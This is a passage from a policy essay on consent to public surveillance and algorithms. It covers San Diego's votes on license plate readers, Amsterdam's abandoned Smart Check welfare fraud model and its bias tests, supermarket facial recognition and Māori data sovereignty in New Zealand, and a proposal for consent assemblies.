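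Campillo offered a different defense before changing sides. Most people carry phones that track their location, and the government can get that data with a warrant. Campillo thought San Diego's use policy protected people better than they protected themselves. The comparison has some force, but people can leave their phones at home, while drivers must display their license plates.

Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who opposed the license plate readers, did not deny that watching "everyone, all the time" could solve crimes. The council had to decide whether that benefit justified the surveillance, and the ordinance required it to consider civil liberties as well as arrests.

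### What decided the outcome

Several California cities voted on Flock readers within a year of each other, under the same state laws and the same federal government:

| City | Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | December 2025 | Keep | 5–3 |
| Oakland | December 2025 | Keep | 7–1 |
| Santa Cruz | January 2026 | End | 6–1 |
| Mountain View | Early 2026 | End | Unanimous |
| San José | March 2026 | Keep, with new limits | Unanimous |
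| San Diego | November 2026 | End | 7–0 |

An ordinance was not enough by itself to end the use of license plate readers, because San Diego and Oakland both had one when they voted to keep their readers. It may not have been necessary either. Santa Cruz and Mountain View ended their contracts, and neither was on Fidler's list of places with such a law in 2020, though they could have passed one since.

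National politics had a large influence. The day after the 2025 vote, Joe LaCava, the council's president, and Lee asked police to look for other suppliers, citing a "significant shift at the federal level" (*Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, 2025). San José's council, however, kept its readers, with new limits, despite growing privacy concerns, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026).

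Evidence of misuse seems to have decided the outcome in several places. In Santa Cruz, reports showed that outside agencies had searched the data for federal immigration officers, according to Santa Cruz Local's *Santa Cruz leaders vote to terminate contract with Flock* (2026). Mountain View's police chief had disclosed that other agencies made unauthorized searches for more than a year, San José Spotlight reported. San Diego's police said they kept their data closed to other agencies, and the misuse that swayed the last two votes came from inside the department.

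Over the decade, the coalition helped shut down the first cameras, pushed for the ordinance and kept filling the council chamber after it lost. By late 2025, more than 60 organizations opposed the readers. But the coalition had made many of the same arguments in 2023 and lost by a wide margin. The change in Washington probably explains why it won a majority in 2026, and the internal affairs case explains why that majority was too large to veto.

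The ordinance required the council to review the readers every year, so opponents did not have to wait for the five-year contract to run out or persuade a reluctant council to schedule a debate. LaCava only had to move the review from December to November. A regular vote gives people who lose the first time another chance, and it would suit other technologies that a city can remove cheaply.

But it is a poor substitute for being asked beforehand. For about three years the readers recorded drivers who had never agreed to it, and deleting the records does not undo the searches police made. A city that shares its records as widely as Oakland does may also be unable to retrieve every copy. The drivers also did not make the decision themselves. Noncitizen immigrants had some of the strongest reasons to fear the cameras, but they could not vote for the council that controlled the cameras. This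 is one reason to ask whether policed groups should have their own veto.

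## Amsterdam: welfare recipients advise against a fraud algorithm

Unlike San Diego, whose council gave the people recorded by police cameras no separate say, Amsterdam consulted the people its system would affect. In late 2021 the city presented its Participation Council, an advisory body that included people living on benefits, with a plan for an algorithm that would check welfare applications. The members told the city to stop, but it used their criticism to improve the algorithm and then tested it on real applicants.

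Few Dutch welfare recipients get even this much say. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 thesis on Rotterdam's benefits system, cites earlier research showing that cities neither tell recipients about projects that use their data nor invite them to help develop these projects.

### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to investigators if it looks suspicious. The investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, which can delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from the city's welfare policy adviser Harry Bodaar in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article came out of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review,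 the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

The city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how much each input raises or lowers a score and adds up the effects, so staff can see why an application scored high. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Under the procedure in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

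The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the prejudices of the people who had carried them out. These cases were also unusual in that more than half had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

City officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with serious errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. They also wanted to show that a government could use a fraud algorithm fairly. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the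 scandal in 2021.

### The Participation Council's answer

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city on work and welfare whether or not the city asked. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the development team explained the algorithm's purpose, its data and inputs, the bias analysis done so far and how staff would use the scores. The members asked questions, attended two more meetings and then discussed the plan among themselves.

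In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought processing so much personal data was "disproportionate" when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Most broadly, they objected that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

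The process met some of the standards of free, prior and informed consent. The city asked the members before it scored any live applications, but two years after design began. It gave them a detailed explanation, but they could not have known about the model's worst biases, because the city did not find those biases until a test in May 2022. The city also kept the final decision, so the process was consultation rather than consent.

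It is less clear whom the members could speak for. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam were on welfare at the end of 2024, but Smart Check would score new applicants, some of whom had never received benefits. A person who loses a job next spring cannot join a council of applicants this year. Current recipients and their advocates were a sensible substitute because they knew what an investigation was like. A panel chosen by lottery would be another option.

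### Advice that improved the algorithm

The development team removed age and other inputs that might lead to discrimination, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But the city did not follow the main advice, which was to stop. It had the approval of its own data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the journalists, adding that the members were very afraid of another scandal. He may well be right that no version would have satisfied them, in which case their answer was a sincere refusal, as Sarayaku's was, rather than an attempt to get better terms. Their fear was reasonable so soon after the childcare scandal, and the letter gave arguments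 the city could check.

openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm. This is true, but the members wanted the algorithm stopped, and their criticism helped the city to continue with it. Critics of a system face a dilemma here. If they explain what is wrong with it, its developers can fix those faults and say that the affected people helped to design it. If they only say no, a worse version may go ahead. Norway's Sami Parliament faced a similar problem.

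Removing age probably made the algorithm fairer, so the members were right to object to using it. A city could reduce the dilemma by asking separately whether the project should go ahead and what to change if it does. It would then have to publish the first answer wherever it took credit for the second.

The complaint about democratic control got the weakest response. The city listed Smart Check in the Algorithm Register in spring 2023, but elected council members learned about the project only in March, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. San Diego's ordinance would have required a vote.

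### Bias before and after reweighting

For the May 2022 test, the city ran the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then reviewed the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

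These comparisons depend on what counts as fair. The city wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group, because needless investigations harm the people investigated. In one set of results, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But 40 percent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 percent of the non-Dutch, so by that measure it was unfair to the Dutch. When groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, reducing one of these gaps generally widens another. The city's choice was defensible, but it was a political judgment about who should bear the errors. IJmker thought politicians should have debated such questions.

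The city also measured its caseworkers' performance, which governments rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the training data between errors and traits common among non-Western applicants.

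This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other people had widened. The city had not looked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. There are too many such combinations to test them all.

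In the city's internal tests, the corrected model was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. De Koning saw the results as a reason to continue.

### Two accounts of the pilot

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says the model was used from June. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

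The city reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer applications. The bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists reported that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing which to flag. They also reported that the bias had reversed since the first test, so that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

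The city and the journalists may partly be using different measures. If caseworkers would have flagged 70 applications, 40 of them wrongly (57 percent), and the model flagged 100, 55 of them wrongly (55 percent), the city could say that the share of false positives had fallen, while the journalists could say that 15 more people had been investigated needlessly.

Neither side had a clean comparison between the model and caseworkers. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, which left no caseworkers' flags to compare with the model's. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their figures and code. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists'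 tests on the real data and sent back totals. However, the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The 0.56 threshold was probably too low, because the training cases were much more suspicious than ordinary applications. That would explain the extra flags, and the city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot included equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 44 women and 36 men. Women would then be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a difference of eight people could easily arise even if the model treated both sexes alike. "Inconclusive" may therefore be a fair description of the bias results. The city still had a good reason to stop, because it had promised to prevent discrimination and could not show that it had.

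De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. De Zwart recommended ending the project in early November 2023, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped it later that month. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias." The city council discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and accepted the decision on April 17.

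The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If Smart Check had saved the projected €2.4 million a year, it would have paid for itself within three months, so the spending was not an unreasonable risk. But IJmker recalled a colleague asking whether the city could have hired people to contact residents in person instead.

The Participation Council was right to worry about discrimination, but the project ran for another 20 months after its letter. The council closed as of 2024. Sarayaku's assembly did not depend on Ecuador for its existence, but an advisory body like Amsterdam's can disappear, and what its members learned from one project may then be lost before the next.

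### The proportionality argument on 1,000 applications

The Participation Council's argument about proportionality is easier to judge with numbers. If 1,000 people apply and 3 percent of the applications are fraudulent, as the letter said, then 30 are fraudulent and 970 are honest, counting innocent mistakes as honest.

The example also assumes that caseworkers flag 7 percent of applications, or 70, and are correct in 30 percent of those cases, or 21. The 30 percent is a guess, though it fits Bodaar's statement that more than half of investigations find nothing. The table compares the caseworkers with two hypothetical models. The first performs as the city hoped, flagging 50 applications, half of them correctly. The second is closer to the journalists' account of the pilot. It flags 100 applications and is correct as often as the caseworkers.

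| Who screens | Applications flagged | Fraud found | Honest people investigated | Fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 70 | 21 | 49 | 9 |
| Model as the city hoped | 50 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Model that flags more, with the same accuracy | 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 |

If the model worked as hoped, it would find four more frauds and spare 24 honest people an investigation. With the less accurate model, the city would find nine more frauds but investigate 21 more honest people. Either model would score all 970 honest applicants. The Participation Council objected to processing everyone's data to find so few frauds, and that objection would apply even to a more accurate model.

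The city had a reasonable reply. Caseworkers already read every application, and the model's inputs came from application files and the population register, so it would not bring anyone new under scrutiny. For an honest applicant, a computer score is also much less intrusive than a home visit. If the model had worked as hoped, many applicants might have preferred it to the caseworkers. Officials also wanted to catch innocent mistakes before they turned into debts, a benefit the 3 percent figure leaves out.

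But fraud is so rare that a model wrongly flagging just 3 percent of honest applicants would cause 29 needless investigations, almost one for every fraudulent application. The city's case therefore depended on high accuracy, which the pilot did not demonstrate. De Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown the algorithm was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

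### Going back to biased caseworkers

A serious objection to stopping is that the city went back to a screening process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision." The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

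Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the Participation Council had always pointed this out. The members had asked the city to drop the algorithm, not to leave the caseworkers as they were. But a veto over new systems would have blocked the algorithm without improving the existing process. If the city had stopped in March 2022, it might not have learned how its caseworkers' errors were distributed, since it measured them as a benchmark for the model.

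The objection would be stronger if Smart Check had been shown to do better than caseworkers, but in the pilot it may have wrongly flagged the same groups as they did, and more often. The city could address human bias directly by testing caseworkers' decisions every year. It could also investigate a small random sample of applications to see whom caseworkers wrongly suspect and whom they miss. This would mean investigating a few honest people, but it would show the true error rate, which past investigations cannot do because they covered only suspicious cases.

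Critics of Smart Check also had different priorities. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more concerned about living costs that rose faster than benefits, the duty to report every change in a recipient's life, and the city's distrust of recipients. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Asking people only to consent to a finished proposal gives them no way to suggest a different one. Bodaar said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

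### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act will require some checks before other cities deploy similar systems. *Article 27*, reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. Before first using most kinds of high-risk AI system, they must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so a system like Smart Check would probably need an assessment.

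The assessment has six parts:

- how the organization will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- how it could harm them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the organization will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organization must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, and update the assessment if circumstances change. But Article 27 does not require it to get the affected people's consent, or to consult them at all. Even Peru's law requires consultation. *Recital 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says organizations "could involve" representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

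Organizations must comply from December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. On November 16, 2026, the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that organizations will have to fill in, and it is taking comments until January 15, 2027. An amendment adopted in July 2026 had delayed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

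The amendment also lets more organizations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) limits this to exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. Testing for bias could protect people like Amsterdam's applicants, but it also requires the government to process more data about them, which the Participation Council had opposed.

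Article 27 would probably have changed little in Amsterdam. The city had already assessed the algorithm's effects on privacy and human rights, planned for human oversight and consulted people on welfare. It went ahead with the pilot after the people it consulted told it to stop, and the new rule would still allow that.

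## New Zealand: facial recognition in shops and Māori claims over data

New Zealand's rules on face scanning go further than the EU's Article 27 in one respect. They require organizations to consider the cultural effects on Māori, the country's Indigenous people, who make up nearly a fifth of the population, before using the technology. But each organization judges those effects itself. Many Māori researchers and tribal leaders argue that Māori should govern data about Māori. That claim now applies to ordinary shopping, because supermarkets across the country have begun scanning customers' faces.

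### How a supermarket recognizes a face

Foodstuffs North Island franchises more than 300 stores, including the New World and Pak'nSave supermarkets. Some had used facial recognition since at least 2018, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a proper trial, which ran in 25 supermarkets from February 8 to September 7, 2024.

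Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the current procedure. Cameras capture the face of everyone who walks in, and software converts each image into a template, a digital signature that it compares with those on the store's watchlist. If none is similar enough, the system deletes the image and template within 60 seconds. Otherwise, it alerts staff, and two trained employees must agree on the match before anyone acts.

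Staff build the watchlist from security footage. They can add people they reasonably believe have assaulted, threatened or abused someone, damaged property, stolen high-value goods or defied a ban imposed for such behavior. No conviction is required. Offenders stay on the list for up to two years and accomplices for three months. Staff may not add anyone under 18 or with a disability, and stores do not share their lists. People can ask to be removed, but the store decides whether to remove them.

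The software raises an alert only if two images score at least 93 percent. The threshold was 90 percent when the trial began and 92.5 percent by the end. The score measures how alike the images are, not the chance that they show the same person, which also depends on how many visitors are on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people enter a store in a day and two of them are on the list. If the software recognises both and wrongly matches one in 5,000 of the other visitors, it would raise two correct alerts and about two false ones, so about half the alerts would be wrong.

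### What the trial found

The cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). They produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches, leaving almost a third unconfirmed. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that staff also approached nine people after mistaking them for someone on the watchlist, and asked two of them to leave.

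After the trial, Consumer NZ reported Foodstuffs as saying that staff had spoken to only about half of the people who triggered alerts. If so, staff made nine mistakes in about 870 approaches, or roughly one in 97. Dividing the nine mistakes by all 226 million scans makes the error rate look negligible because most of those scans never led to an alert.

The analytics firm Scarlatti, which evaluated the trial, estimated that serious harm fell by 16 percent. BusinessDesk's *Foodstuffs’ facial recognition trial reduces harm incidents by 16%* reports that this meant about 100 fewer incidents of assault, abuse and other aggressive or disorderly conduct, and that Scarlatti attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders. Foodstuffs North Island now puts the reduction at about 115 incidents. For the longer period up to July 2026, it reports an estimated 13 percent fall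 in serious harm and a 23 percent fall in shoplifting.

Consumer NZ challenged an early estimate of 130 avoided incidents. Foodstuffs had recently reported 130 incidents of assault or abuse in six months across all 320 of its North Island stores, so it was hard to see how 25 stores could have avoided the same number. The two figures probably count different things. If 115 incidents were 16 percent of the expected total, the evaluator must have expected about 720 in the trial stores. Either the evaluator defined serious harm much more broadly than Foodstuffs did in its 320-store figure, or the trial stores recorded incidents far more thoroughly. Foodstuffs refused to give Consumer NZ the data that could have settled the question.

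### The wrong woman in Rotorua

On April 2, 2024, Te Ani Solomon, a Māori business analyst, was shopping at the New World Westend supermarket in Rotorua when two employees told her that she was banned and had to leave. She showed them three forms of identification, but they kept questioning her identity in front of her 13-year-old son. Solomon saw a picture on a phone they were holding of what looked like another Māori woman, wearing a cap. She had not known that the store was running a facial recognition trial (Conchie, 2024, *Supermarket facial recognition trial*). Foodstuffs apologized for "a genuine case of human error."

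The Privacy Commissioner's inquiry attributed all nine mistakes to human error. But the two-person check is the part of the system meant to catch the software's false matches, so when the check fails, the system has failed. Solomon thought the technology made staff "feel justified" in trusting the match over the identification. Webster called this the "computer says yes" risk.

Solomon took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail says she'll keep* (2024) reports her saying that Foodstuffs had argued it was the wrong target because the store was owner-operated. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition* no longer lists New World Westend among the stores using the system.

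It is not known whether the system makes more mistakes with Māori than with other people. Webster's office said in 2024 that even the most accurate software was more likely to produce false matches for people of color, particularly women. But RNZ reports that newer tests show much less bias. Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people its staff misidentified, citing privacy. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data and AI ethicist, told Consumer NZ that staff could at least have noted whether a person was obviously not white.

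Even good records would have shown little after seven months. If Māori made up 20 percent of shoppers and the system treated everyone alike, the chance that four or more of the nine people were Māori would still be about 9 percent. Foodstuffs would need to keep such records for years, or test the software on Māori volunteers. As in Amsterdam, checking for bias means collecting more sensitive data about the people whom that bias might harm.

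### The Commissioner's findings and the biometric code

In June 2025 Webster found that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. The intrusion was high because the cameras captured every visitor's face, but the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. Webster warned that the software came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population, so his office could not be sure it was fair to Māori and Pacific people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* adds that he expected Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and staff responses.

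A Biometric Processing Privacy Code took effect on November 3, 2025, and organizations already using biometrics had until August 3, 2026, to comply. Organizations must have reasonable grounds to believe their system is proportionate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Is your biometric system proportionate* explains that this means weighing the benefit against the privacy risk and considering cultural effects on Māori.

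Under the code, a public benefit such as safer staff and customers only has to outweigh the privacy risk, while a private benefit such as reducing a store's losses from theft has to outweigh it substantially. Retailers therefore have a good legal reason to present facial recognition as a safety measure, even though Foodstuffs estimates that it has cut shoplifting by more than it has cut serious harm.

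The law firm Bell Gully writes in its guide *Biometrics regulation arrives* that considering the effects on Māori may include considering data sovereignty and tikanga, or Māori custom. Foodstuffs, for example, offers people it misidentifies a process based on tikanga. Tahu Kukutai, a professor of demography at the University of Waikato, argued that the safeguard in the draft code "falls short of Māori expectations" (Biometric Update's *Maori expert criticizes New Zealand's biometric code*). Her concerns about biometrics include racial profiling, misidentification and excessive surveillance.

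Kukutai's criticism is fair if the standard is consent. A company has to take Māori into account, but it can conclude that its system is proportionate even if they object. Under the Commissioner's guidance, whether people have freely authorized the collection and whether the organization has consulted them are only factors in judging the privacy risk.

### The retailers' case and the spread of the cameras

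Retailers say the same people keep coming back to threaten their staff. Foodstuffs North Island recorded 7,257 harmful events in its stores in 2025, up 5.9 percent in a year. Between 2023 and 2025, repeat offenders committed 58 percent of recorded crime in the stores with facial recognition. The company says police do not attend thefts under $1,000, and that guards who rely on memory miss offenders or are off shift when they return. Guards relying on memory can also accuse the wrong person, though there is no count of how often they did.

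Workers have the most to gain from a safer shop. Before Solomon's visit, a duty manager at New World Westend had ended up in hospital after an alleged assault by a customer. Denva Wren, head of safety at the rival chain Woolworths, said some staff had faced death threats and stalking. The homeware and sports retailer Briscoe Group says its staff are grateful for the cameras, although that is the employer's account. Nicholas Dynon, a security consultant, has questioned the claim that retail violence is rising, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*.

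Other retailers have followed Foodstuffs:

| Retailer | Use of facial recognition |
|---|---|
| Foodstuffs North Island | 31 supermarkets by December 2026 |
| Foodstuffs South Island | Three-store trial ended in January 2026; expanding to a fourth store |
| Briscoe Group | Trial in 18 stores from September 2025 |
| Bunnings (hardware) | Two stores in April 2026, then 32 more in May |
| Woolworths | Trial in two Auckland supermarkets, announced in December 2026 |

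The South Island trial produced 531 confirmed matches and no misidentifications, according to Foodstuffs South Island's *Facial Recognition*. Bunnings plans to use the cameras in all its New Zealand stores. Woolworths waited for others to test the technology, then compared four suppliers' systems in an office. Woolworths says incidents involving weapons have risen 360 percent in four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). Government safeguards for retailers were still unfinished at the time.

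### Why a sign at the door is not consent

Foodstuffs posts large signs in English and Māori at store entrances to tell customers about the cameras. Walking past a sign is a weak form of consent, especially at a supermarket. Jon Duffy, the chief executive of Consumer NZ, pointed out that many New Zealanders have no choice about where they shop. Solomon could switch to a supermarket without facial recognition, but a shopper in a small town with one supermarket might have to drive a long way to do the same.

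Individual consent would not work well here, because if customers could opt out of being scanned, the people on the watchlist would be the first to do so. That is a good reason to let a community decide, as FPIC does for land, but nobody asked the communities around these stores. Foodstuffs says its research found that 89 percent of adults accept facial recognition "if it helps reduce harm." That wording assumes the benefit, and respondents were not deciding whether their own supermarket should install it.

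Foodstuffs consulted two external Māori data specialists, and in August 2026 it was still talking to representatives of iwi (Māori tribes) and to Māori employees. These talks could improve the system, but by then the cameras had been running for more than two years. Bunnings also consulted a Māori expert. Such advisers may win protections, but the company picks them, so their involvement does not show that any iwi agrees.

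### The basis of Māori data sovereignty

The Māori claim to govern data starts with the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed in 1840. The Māori text promises chiefs *tino rangatiratanga*, or full authority, over their lands, villages and *taonga*, meaning treasured things, while the English text promises "possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty argue that data about Māori people, language, culture and resources can be taonga, so Māori should decide how others collect and use that data.

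Māori claims over data are easier to accept for a recording of an elder's songs than for a few seconds of supermarket footage. Advocates reply that a face can show ancestry and family likeness, and sometimes bears *moko*, facial tattoos that can record a person's descent. A system that makes more mistakes with Māori also affects them as a group. The Treaty of Waitangi does not settle the matter in court, because New Zealand's courts generally enforce it only where legislation refers to it, and because it binds the Crown rather than private companies such as supermarket chains.

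The most detailed plan for putting the claim into practice is the Māori Data Governance Model, published in 2023 by Te Kāhui Raraunga, a charitable trust set up to carry out the data work of iwi leaders. Māori data experts wrote it for government agencies. Under the model, Māori would have authority over decisions about data at every stage, from collection and storage to reuse. Foodstuffs North Island says it assessed its cameras against the model, but the company's published report does not give the result. A company can learn from assessing itself, but under the model the authority still belongs to Māori.

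Māori also build AI on their own terms. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, created speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that local speakers contributed. It kept control of the recordings and licenses their use under Māori principles of guardianship. People can therefore support data sovereignty and still accept AI, including some uses of cameras. Taiuru, one of the sharpest critics of the Foodstuffs trial, called it irresponsible to test the system in areas with many Māori and Pacific residents (Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024)), and also wanted the company to collect better evidence about whom it harmed.

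### OCAP and CARE

First Nations in Canada developed a similar set of rules, called OCAP, in 1998 after decades of having no control over research on their communities. The name stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation collectively owns information about its community, controls how others collect and use it, and can see it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce because a university cannot reuse files that only the First Nation has.

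The CARE principles, published by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They were meant to balance the open data movement, which makes data easy to find and share but rarely addresses who should benefit. OCAP sets out what a First Nation may do with its data, while CARE also sets duties for everyone else who uses Indigenous data and applies more easily across countries. But a company can claim to be responsible and ethical without giving anything up, whereas it is obvious whether a community holds the data.

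Foodstuffs protects privacy by keeping its facial data in New Zealand and limiting who can see them. But under OCAP's standard, the stores possess the data and the company controls them. Holding the data might not be the right goal for Māori here, since few people would want their iwi to keep a list of suspected shoplifters. Māori would benefit more from authority over whether a store may run the system and the power to inspect its errors.

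### When consent to one use becomes consent to others

The experience of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, shows why people need to keep control of their data after they hand it over. Starting in 1990, members gave blood samples to researchers at Arizona State University, hoping to find out why so many of them had diabetes. The consent form referred more broadly to studying the causes of behavioral and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations.

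Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai member, discovered this in 2003 at a student's presentation at the university. Members sued, and the lead geneticist maintained that the wording on the form allowed the later work. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the original consent covered the later work.

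Broad consent helps science because researchers cannot foresee every useful question, and asking again takes time and money. But the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon, which affected members who had never given blood. Individual donors could not consent to such research on the whole tribe's behalf. Under FPIC, the researchers would have had to return to the tribe before each new kind of study.

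A face template is as easy to reuse as a blood sample. Foodstuffs bars its supplier from training software on the images and says it gives the data to law enforcement only when legally compelled. But the company writes these rules and can revise them within the limits of the law. Foodstuffs' current watchlist rules cover theft of high-value goods, while Foodstuffs South Island says it lists only people who have been violent, threatening or aggressive. If shoppers had agreed to cameras that look for violent people, adding thieves to the watchlist should require asking shoppers again.

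### The UN and the question of who decides

International law gives this argument some support. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognizes their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including "human and genetic resources." The article fits the Havasupai samples well but does not mention photographs of shoppers. In 2025, when AI was the theme of the UN's International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples, Secretary-General António Guterres said AI could help preserve endangered languages, but could also repeat old patterns of exclusion if Indigenous peoples had no meaningful part in it. In July 2026 Indigenous leaders took their concerns about data centers on their lands to the UN. Neither the declaration nor these later statements require a supermarket to obtain consent.

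If it did, someone would have to answer on behalf of Māori, and several bodies could claim that role. Te Kāhui Raraunga works on behalf of iwi leaders, and Te Mana Raraunga is a separate network of Māori researchers and data specialists. In Rotorua, the local iwi could claim authority over what happens on their land. But many Māori live far from their own iwi's territory, and some do not know which iwi they belong to. The local iwi might therefore approve a camera that scans members of a dozen other iwi, much as a Wet'suwet'en band council could sign for land belonging to another community's houses.

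To exclude Māori shoppers, a facial recognition system would first have to work out who is Māori, which would be a worse intrusion. An iwi's refusal would therefore have to end its use for everyone in the store, including non-Māori staff who want the protection and have no vote in the iwi.

Because each store has its own watchlist and can run its cameras alone, one community could refuse facial recognition without blocking it elsewhere. Local iwi could have a guaranteed role in that decision because of the Treaty of Waitangi and because Māori may bear more of the system's errors. Other shoppers and the stores' workers would also need a say, but no existing body represents all of them.

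## Consent assemblies: a proposal for groups that have no government of their own

Several bodies could claim to speak for Māori, but nobody can claim to speak for the people a fraud model scores as high risk, because they have never met, have no leaders and usually do not know their own scores. One proposal is to create a temporary body for them, called a consent assembly. It is a kind of mini-public, which is a panel of residents chosen by lottery to study a question and decide or advise on it. A consent assembly would consider whether a company or government may use people's data in a particular way.

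### Groups that exist only in the data

Philosophers and lawyers who write about "group privacy" argue that a classifier can wrong a group as well as its individual members. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) use the passengers on a bus to explain where such groups come from. Someone looking for children who need an adult with them will pick out one set of passengers, while someone offering a discount to retired people will pick out another. The purpose creates the group, so there may be nobody to ask until a developer has decided what to look for. The editors conclude that profiling can violate a group's privacy even if its members never find out. Kammourieh, Baar and colleagues add that even the analysts may not realize they have singled out a group.

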